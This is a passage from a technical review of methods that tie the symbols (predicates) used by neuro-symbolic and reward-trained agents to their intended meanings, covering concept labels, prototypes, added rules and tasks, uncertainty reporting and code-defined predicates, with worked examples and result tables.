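There is also a theoretical reason to expect reward to teach an agent about the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to reach many different goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its design or training. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully, and at least two actions. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the effects of its actions don't change over time. The agent is given a goal, written in the same kind of temporal logic as the instructions for Pannacci's agent, and chooses its actions without randomness.

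The theorem also requires competence. For every goal made up of at most $n$ successive subgoals, the agent must succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

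Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 80% of the time, and that the agent achieves 80% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 41 subgoals. The error is then at most √(0.32/32) = 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require the agent to do as well on goals with up to 4,001 subgoals.

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the agent pushes the door 40 times and can choose between two goals, having it open more than $k$ times or having it open at most $k$ times. A perfect agent picks "more than 31" over "at most 31", but "at most 32" over "more than 32". This switch shows that the door opens about 32 times out of 40. An agent that chose at random would fail too often to meet the competence condition.

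The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices can be perfect for every goal that concerns only the next state and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Even agents that plan far ahead needn't know about rare events, because the possible error is large compared with a small transition probability $P$.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to settings with hidden information and randomness. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt concerns changes in the environment rather than the goal. It states that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of these changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what.

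The theorem doesn't show that a capable enough ladder program must use `left_of` to mean "left of". It doesn't apply to the current program, which has only one goal. Even if the program could pursue thousands, the proof uses only the agent's choices, and two agents can make identical choices with different predicates. For instance, when the program learned its own rules, it could swap `left_of` and `right_of` and still walk to the same ladders. The algorithm would recover the same model of the game from both versions.

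The recovered model also consists of probabilities of moving between states, and the theorem takes those states as given. The model doesn't group the states into those where the character is left of the ladder and those where it isn't. An engineer could group them this way using the coordinates in each state, but then the meaning of "left of" would come from the engineer.

The theorem limits how much an agent can ignore. The car that stops for red lights and pedestrians can treat them alike because it has only one task. If it also had to reach goals for which a red light and a person in the road led to different results, some part of the system would have to register the difference, though not necessarily the output called `pedestrian`.

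### Concepts that are present but unused

In the video game Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with its paddle, so the two stay at nearly the same height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents trained on Pong had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Such an agent can beat the usual opponent but would fail against one that waited in a corner.

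Delfosse and colleagues found the problem in Pong by using a *concept bottleneck*, which makes the agent choose its actions based only on a list of named concepts, such as the positions of objects and the distances between them. Because every decision passes through the list, people can check which concepts it depends on. Nobody had reported this problem in Pong before, although the game had been a standard test for years. The researchers also used the bottleneck to correct the problem.

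A probe might well have missed this. The ball's position is on the screen, so a classifier could probably have read it from the agent's activations, which would have suggested that the agent was following the ball. A chess engine can also represent information without using it to choose a move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. Earlier research had found signs that Leela looks ahead at future moves, and the paper reports that learned preferences can override that look-ahead.

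Human concepts can also become harder to detect in a network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a 270-million-parameter chess network of grandmaster strength. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. AlphaZero shows a similar drop for a few concepts, including threats. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts as intermediate steps, then discards them or stores them in a form that a simple probe can't read.

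Searching for human concepts also biases the results towards them. McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero for a list of concepts that people had written down, so we learn little from the results about the rest of its activity. In the Sokoban network, the researchers could not describe any pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. In CoinRun, nearly all the clear features were in one layer out of five, and later layers seemed to mix objects in ways that were hard to decipher. These studies establish that reward can produce recognisable concepts, but not what share of an agent's concepts are recognisable.

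For named predicates, the most important limitation of a probe is that it learns from labels. The hallway robot's `left_up` is true exactly when the left switch is down. A probe trained to detect a raised switch would give that output a negative weight and get every picture right. The probe finds the concept in the network, but the robot's own explanations are still wrong every time.

The same could happen in the car if separate parts of its network detected lamps and people but both fed `red_light`. Probes on the earlier layers would find two distinct concepts, and intervening on either would make the car stop or go as expected. The rules still couldn't distinguish a lamp from a person, because they receive only the merged output.

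## Methods that tie a predicate to its intended meaning

A probe can find separate detectors for lamps and people inside the car's network even when the output named `red_light` merges them. To make the output's meaning match its name, an engineer can change the training signal, the rules, the range of tasks or the network. Each change rules out some wrong meanings that would otherwise fit the task. Researchers have tried most of these methods on systems that learn from correct answers, such as the sum of two digits, but only a few on agents that learn from reward.

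### Labels for the predicate itself

In *concept supervision*, people mark whether the predicate is true in some of the training examples, and training penalises the network when it disagrees:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ comes from the final answer or the reward, $L_{\text{concept}}$ measures disagreement with the labels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels count.

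The number of labels needed to fix a predicate's meaning depends on how the network reads its input. Suppose a hallway lamp is on if exactly one of two switches is up. If the network takes in the whole picture, 16 mappings from actual to predicted switch positions always predict the lamp correctly. Labelling the pictures with both switches down reduces these to 8, and only labelling all four combinations leaves just the intended mapping. If the same network reads each switch separately, the only shortcut is to swap "up" and "down", and a single labelled switch rules it out.

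Marconato and colleagues point out that in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could produce labels cheaply, but they get even some basic visual concepts wrong. If the system also learns its rules, it can learn wrong ones even when its concepts are accurate.

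Labels can also help less in practice than they should in theory. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the MNIST-EvenOdd task, in which a network receives two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The two digits are both even or both odd, and only 16 of the 100 possible pairs occur in training. The researchers added labels for every 4 and every 9. For a network that reads each digit separately, these labels should determine every digit except 1 and 5. Once 4 is known, 4 + 6 = 10 gives 6, and then 0 + 6 = 6 gives 0. Similarly, 4 + 8 = 12 gives 8, and then 2 + 8 = 10 gives 2. Once 9 is known, 3 + 9 = 12 gives 3, and then 3 + 7 = 10 gives 7. The digits 1 and 5 occur only with each other, so any two readings that add up to 6 still fit. Yet the average F1 score for the digits stayed at 0.22 or below in all three systems tested.

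### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia got far better results from fewer labels by changing how the network uses them. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The average embedding of a concept's labelled examples is the concept's *prototype*, and the network classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|z - m_c\|^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\|z - m_{c'}\|^2)}$$

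Here $z$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $m_c$ is the prototype of concept $c$. If the squared distances from $z$ to the prototypes of 3, 5 and 8 are 1, 2 and 5, and all other prototypes are far away, the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%.

Prototypes also change what the network learns from a wrong answer. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give an example with a picture of a dog and rules such as "dogs and cats are mammals". When a network with an ordinary design breaks a rule, it receives a correction of about 1.0 for each of "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark". With prototypes, the corrections are about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.0005 for "shark", because the picture's embedding lies closest to the dogs. Training therefore favours satisfying the rules with concepts that the picture resembles.

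The main experiments used one labelled image per concept for the digits and for Kand-Logic, a task with patterns of coloured shapes. For BDD-OIA, the collection of dashcam images behind the car example, the researchers used 126 labelled frames. This table shows the average F1 score for the concepts in one system, DeepProbLog:

| Task | No concept labels | Labels used to pretrain an ordinary network | Prototypes |
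|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving images | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

For the first two tasks, the pretrained network also got more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images, so the prototypes' advantage on digits doesn't come from having more labels. On Kand-Logic, most of the improvement in the concepts came from the labels, and the prototypes added little. The prototypes did improve the final answers, with 99% accuracy compared with 81% after pretraining and 50% without labels.

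The method needs a label for nearly every concept. Leaving one Kand-Logic concept without an example lowered the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving two without examples lowered it to 0.42.

The prototype method also doesn't work every time. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, 2026) ran it on MNIST-EvenOdd with a different rule-based loss, for which Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported an F1 score of 0.98. They averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.20, because some runs still ended in shortcuts.

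Soft-PNet does not need a new loss function for each task. Before training, a program lists combinations of concepts that obey the rules. For each training example, Soft-PNet keeps several combinations that give the right answer, scores them using the prototypes, and trains the network towards a weighted average of them. It also keeps trying random alternatives.

Suppose two images show a 3 and a 7, and the only label is their sum, 10. The prototypes give the first image a 50% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8, and the second a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 2. If the candidate pairs are (3, 7) and (8, 2), their scores are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 88% and 12%. Training therefore pushes the network's estimate that the first image is a 3 from 50% towards 88%, a clearer correction than either the sum or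 the prototypes alone would support.

An older version of this search, without prototypes, classified 27% of the digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd and 32% on small Sudoku boards. Galván-López and colleagues reached 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% on the Sudoku boards. Kand-Logic has too many valid combinations to list, but using a representative sample of them nearly matched the ordinary prototype method.

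They attribute the success mainly to the labelled examples, but considering several candidate combinations seems to matter at least as much. In their own tests on Sudoku, removing the labelled examples lowered digit accuracy from 98.6% to 90.0%, while keeping only one candidate combination lowered it to 73.0%.

### Why prototypes both help and fail on driving images

Marconato and colleagues list both concept supervision and prototypes as failing to prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, while Andolfi and Giunchiglia present the same dataset as a success for prototypes. Both are right by their own standards. With prototypes, the concept F1 score doubled to 0.16, and concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network merged far fewer situations. But an F1 score of 0.16 is still too low for anyone to rely on the car's explanations, and the accuracy of its actions fell from 77% to 63%.

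The theory behind prototypes helps explain the difference. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that labelling one example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as labelling every example, provided that the images of each concept form their own cluster among the embeddings. This condition is realistic for handwritten digits, since each image contains only one digit. It is less realistic for dashcam frames, since one frame can contain a traffic light, three cars and a pedestrian, and the network received a single list of 2,048 numbers for the whole frame. Some concepts are also rare. Only 116 of 16,080 training frames carry the label for a person as an obstacle.

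The labels are also a problem because they record the reasons for the car's action, not everything in view. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show a frame in which pedestrians are crossing the road but are not labelled, because a red light already explains why the car stopped. In another frame, a rider is labelled despite having already moved out of the way.

A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would learn a `pedestrian` predicate that means "a person is the reason for stopping". This meaning is quite close to what reward might teach, and the predicate would be dangerous in the ambulance, which drives through the red light but must still detect the person. Concept supervision ties a predicate to the annotators' decisions, so someone has to check that those decisions match the predicate's name. The low F1 score also partly measures agreement with the wrong meaning.

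### Signals that need no concept labels

Some methods add a training signal without requiring people to label the concepts. In *reconstruction*, a second network has to redraw the image from the concept values. If the first network reads both 3 and 5 as 4, the second can't reliably draw the right digit, so training discourages the merger. Reconstruction doesn't prevent swaps, however. If the first network reads every 2 as "3" and every 3 as "2", the second learns to draw a 2 when it receives "3". A few yes-or-no values also carry too little information to redraw a street, so the second network needs extra information, such as the outlines of the objects.

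*Contrastive learning* trains the network to give the same concepts to two altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. This also discourages the network from merging concepts, and it is easier to train. The alterations have to preserve the image's meaning, so a 6 can't be turned upside down, because it would become a 9.

An *entropy* bonus rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often over a batch of examples. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit if the network reads half the digits as 0 and the rest as 1, and 3.32 bits if it uses all ten digits equally. The bonus takes very little compute, but it doesn't depend on which digit gets which name. It also suits digits better than pedestrians, because pedestrians are absent from most frames.

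*Smoothing* keeps the network from becoming too certain of any concept. This prevents confident mistakes, but the network can still split its probability between a right and a wrong combination of concepts that lead to the same answer. Marconato and colleagues warn that strong smoothing conflicts with concept labels and reconstruction, since both need definite values.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several of these signals on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives the F1 score for the digits in three systems that apply the rules in different ways:

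| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for all 4s and 9s | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and these labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and these labels | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

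Marconato and colleagues say that reconstruction prevents all shortcuts in digit addition, but it achieved almost nothing in this version of the task. Combining the entropy bonus with labels worked very well in two of the three systems, probably because the labels fix two digits and the bonus keeps the network from merging the rest. The third system, Semantic Loss, hardly benefited, so a combination that works in one system may not work in another.

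### Adding rules

Adding a rule can exclude a wrong meaning without any labels for the concept. One example is the rule that `red_light` and `green_light` are never both true, which helps only if the training images include pedestrians together with green lights. A new rule also has to be true. This method doesn't work for addition, because one can't add a rule to arithmetic just to make digits easier to learn.

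Takemura and Inoue tested how much extra rules help on MNIST-Half, whose original training data contain only four sums. They added up to three more. Each addition brought new training examples as well as a rule, so the test doesn't separate the two. NeurASP is an older system that calls a logic solver during training, and the figures are digit accuracies:

| Sums in training | Takemura and Inoue's method | NeurASP | Logic Tensor Networks |
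|---|---|---|---|
| 0+0, 0+1, 2+3, 2+4 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 19.1% |
| The same and 0+2 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 19.1% |
| The same, 0+2 and 0+3 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 19.1% |
| The same, 0+2 and 0+4 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 19.1% |
| The same, 0+2, 0+3 and 0+4 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 19.1% |

A network that got every 0 and 1 right and every 2, 3 and 4 wrong would score about 41%. One that gave every image the same digit would score about 19%.

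For a network that reads each digit separately, the sum 0 + 2 = 2 is enough to determine what every digit means, because it fixes 2, and the sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 then fix the other digits. With that sum included, NeurASP learned nearly all the digits, but Takemura and Inoue's method needed two more sums, and Logic Tensor Networks never improved. Excluding every shortcut makes the intended meaning the only perfect solution, but training may still fail to find it.

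A system can learn a concept without labels if it has a rule relating that concept to a labelled one. In a task that replaces the labels for 6 with a rule about upside-down 9s, Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 92.3% of the 6s. Of six other neuro-symbolic systems, one reached 97.7% and the rest stayed below 8%. When 9 was the unlabelled digit instead, their method recognised only 65.6% of the 9s. On another collection of handwritten digits, it recognised 42.4% of the 6s and 19.4% of the 9s.

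### Adding tasks

When a network has to solve several tasks with the same concepts, it can keep a wrong meaning only if that meaning gives the right answers in every task. In the earlier example, a network that reads each digit separately is trained on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Sixty ways of reading the digits give both correct sums. Suppose the network also has to predict the product of each pair, 20 and 6. If it reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, the sum is still 9, but the product is 18, so training would correct the error.

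Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended reading gets the sums and products right. In fact a swap also survives, because 5 + 4 and 5 × 4 give the same results as 4 + 5 and 4 × 5, and likewise for 2 and 3. That leaves four readings. A third task can remove the swaps by asking whether the first digit is larger than the second:

| What the network has to predict | Readings that fit both examples |
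|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

The comparison alone adds less than the product does, but it removes exactly the ambiguity that the product leaves. An extra task is useful when it distinguishes between the concepts that the model confuses.

The ambulance's job would be such a task for the car. Suppose the network trains from the start on ordinary drives, where the car stops for a red light or a pedestrian, and on emergencies, where it stops only for a pedestrian. A separate signal tells the network which kind of drive it is on. Ordinary drives alone allow 27 remappings. Adding emergencies leaves four, and all four get `pedestrian` right, which is the predicate that is dangerous to get wrong. `red_light` would be only partly grounded, because when a pedestrian is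 present the car stops on both kinds of drive, whatever the light shows.

This works equally well with rewards if exactly one action is best in each situation. In the strongest example, Pannacci and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 different instructions, and it learned to name its symbols with over 95% accuracy from reward and the logic of the instructions. However, people have to provide an answer or a reward for every task, and Marconato and colleagues describe designing suitable tasks automatically as an unsolved problem.

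### Reading each object separately

The network's design can also exclude wrong meanings. If the same small network processes each object separately, it can't confuse the concepts of one object with those of another. It also needs fewer examples, because what it learns about one object applies to the others.

Marconato and colleagues describe two agents trained this way on the game with circles and crosses that Garnelo and colleagues introduced. Both agents divide the screen into 25 patches and classify each patch separately, and neither had a problem with shortcuts. But one started with pretrained shape detectors and the other with knowledge of how the game works, so the patches may not be the only reason.

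In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments on Kand-Logic, using separate networks for shape and colour made concept labels much more useful but had almost no effect without them. These results come from their ordinary DeepProbLog networks, with a detector that first isolated each shape. With no concept labels, the F1 score was about 0.25 whether one network handled both shape and colour or each had its own. After pretraining on the labelled examples, the shared network scored 0.58 and the separate ones 0.91.

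Somebody still has to supply a way to separate the objects. A grid of patches works for a game whose objects sit in cells, but a street scene needs an object detector. People train that detector on labels they supply, and its mistakes become mistakes in the predicates.

### Reporting which concepts the task leaves open

When none of these methods can fix a concept's meaning, a system can at least report its uncertainty. The bears method does this by averaging the outputs of several networks that solve the task with different concepts. In the car example, the average would show uncertainty about `red_light` and `pedestrian` but not about green lights. The group still chooses the right action because every network in it does.

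A newer method, NeSyDM, does this with one network. It starts with every concept hidden and fills them in step by step, basing each step on the concepts already filled in. In the hallway with the lamp on, it can label the left switch "up" or "down" with equal probability and then give the right switch the opposite label, which a network with separate outputs can't do. According to Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM's uncertainty estimates are at least as good as those of bears.

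A designer can make the ambulance stop whenever the value of `pedestrian` is uncertain, although the uncertainty doesn't make the predicate better at detecting people. The uncertainty also shows which concepts most need labels. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people to label the concepts bears is least certain about removes shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary system's confidence. The method requires training several networks, or one more complex network.

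### Naming predicates after training

Engineers can also let the system develop its own symbols and name them later. *Deep Symbolic Learning*, by Daniele, Campari and colleagues, describes a system that learns to add handwritten digits without being given the digits or the rules of addition. One network sorts the images into numbered symbols, and a table stores a sum for each pair of symbols. During training, the system picks a symbol for each image, looks up the sum, and raises or lowers its confidence depending on whether the sum was right. Engineers need to set only an upper limit on the number of symbols, because the system learns to ignore any extra ones.

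The task does not determine which symbol stands for which digit. The network might use symbol 7 for all the 2s, as long as the table treats symbol 7 as a 2. Ten symbols can be matched to ten digits in about 3.6 million ways, all of which work equally well for addition. Someone can find out which digit each symbol stands for by checking a few labelled images, then rename the symbols in both the network and the table. This makes the table readable without changing the sums.

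This repairs a swap, but it can't separate concepts the network has merged, as with the car's `red_light`. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend using entropy, contrastive learning or reconstruction to discourage mergers before naming the concepts.

A better name doesn't improve the agent's behaviour either. If someone renamed a faulty `on_ladder` predicate in Kangaroo "on the ladder two floors above", the explanations would be accurate, but the character would still fail to climb most of the ladders because the rule for going up would use the same output.

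### Predicates defined as code

The opposite approach is to define a predicate before anything uses it. GRAIL's alignment loss pulls a network towards a written definition, but the network can move away from it. In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the definition itself is the predicate. Simulated robots are given predicates written as short Python programs that can query a vision-language model.

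For example, to evaluate `Holding(block2)`, the system marks each object in the camera image with a number and asks the model whether the robot is holding block 2. Other predicates use ordinary logic to combine such answers. `OnPlate(block, plate)` is true if the block lies directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate. These predicates resemble Harnad's "zebra", which inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

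The robot starts with basic skills, such as picking up and placing objects, and tries to solve its training tasks. A vision-language model then compares situations where a skill worked with situations where it failed and proposes code for predicates that might explain the difference. It also proposes predicates for properties that changed after an action, and logical extensions of existing predicates. A search adds one predicate at a time, favoring small sets that accurately predict when each skill will succeed. After enough successful plans, the search also favors sets that let the robot plan efficiently.

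Success at the task therefore determines whether a predicate stays in use, but it can't change the predicate's meaning, which a person can read. In the ladder game, by contrast, reward changes what `left_of` means. Liang and colleagues report that their approach learned from less experience and handled unfamiliar tasks better than the methods they compared it with.

The predicate's accuracy depends on how well the model answers the written question. In one example, the robot's arm hides the handle of a jug, so a single image doesn't show whether the robot is holding it. The program therefore also gives the model the previous image, the last action and the predicate's earlier value. This usually helps, but it might mislead the model if the robot has just tried to pick up the jug and missed. If the question contains a vague word such as "evenly", the model would also decide what counts as even.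 An engineer can read the question in the code, but still needs labelled images to find out how often the answers are right.

### Costs for an agent that learns from reward

The methods differ in what people have to supply and in where the meaning comes from:

| Method | What people supply | Source of the meaning | Evidence from training with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Labels for many combinations | Annotators | Pretrained shape detectors in a simple game |
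| Prototypes and soft grounding | About one label per concept | Annotators | None in these studies |
| Reconstruction | A second network | The look of the images, with no names | Garnelo and colleagues' prototype, which built its symbols before reward |
| Entropy and smoothing | A weight or limit to tune | None | None in these studies |
| Added rules | Rules that are true in every case | The people who write the rules | No separate test |
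| Added tasks | A reward for each task | The people who write the tasks | 10,000 instructions with known logic |
| Separate objects | A detector or a grid | The detector's makers | Two agents that also had other help |
| bears and NeSyDM | More computing | None, since they only report doubt | None in these studies |
| Naming afterwards | Labels or a description | Annotators, or whoever describes the symbols | Baugh and colleagues' definitions for unnamed predicates |
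| Code | Basic skills and a vision-language model | The code and the model | Success at robot tasks instead of a numerical return |

Giving predicates better meanings can improve or reduce performance. GRAIL's rough definitions nearly tripled the reward in Kangaroo, where reward-only training had got stuck. On the driving images, prototypes improved the concepts but made the actions worse, possibly because a merged detector is easier to learn than two separate ones and is good enough for deciding when to stop. Pushing the network to separate the concepts would then make its decisions depend on detectors that don't work well yet.

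An agent that learns from reward also collects its own data, and the experiments with labelled answers don't reproduce this. Labels from the start of training may not cover the screens a skilled agent reaches, and an embedding that separates the early screens may not separate the later ones. But labels can also cover situations that the agent doesn't reach in its own play. The agents that never refilled their oxygen in Seaquest would probably never have learned `full_divers` by playing, but a person could label a few screens that show six divers on board.

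Kangaroo would be a good place to test combining reward with prototypes or a few labels. One labelled screen with the character on a ladder shows which of the three ladders counts, which can't be learned from the reward for going up alone. The network that computes `on_ladder` also has only two inputs. Researchers could compare a few labels with GRAIL's definitions by measuring both the return and the share of screens on which the predicate is right.
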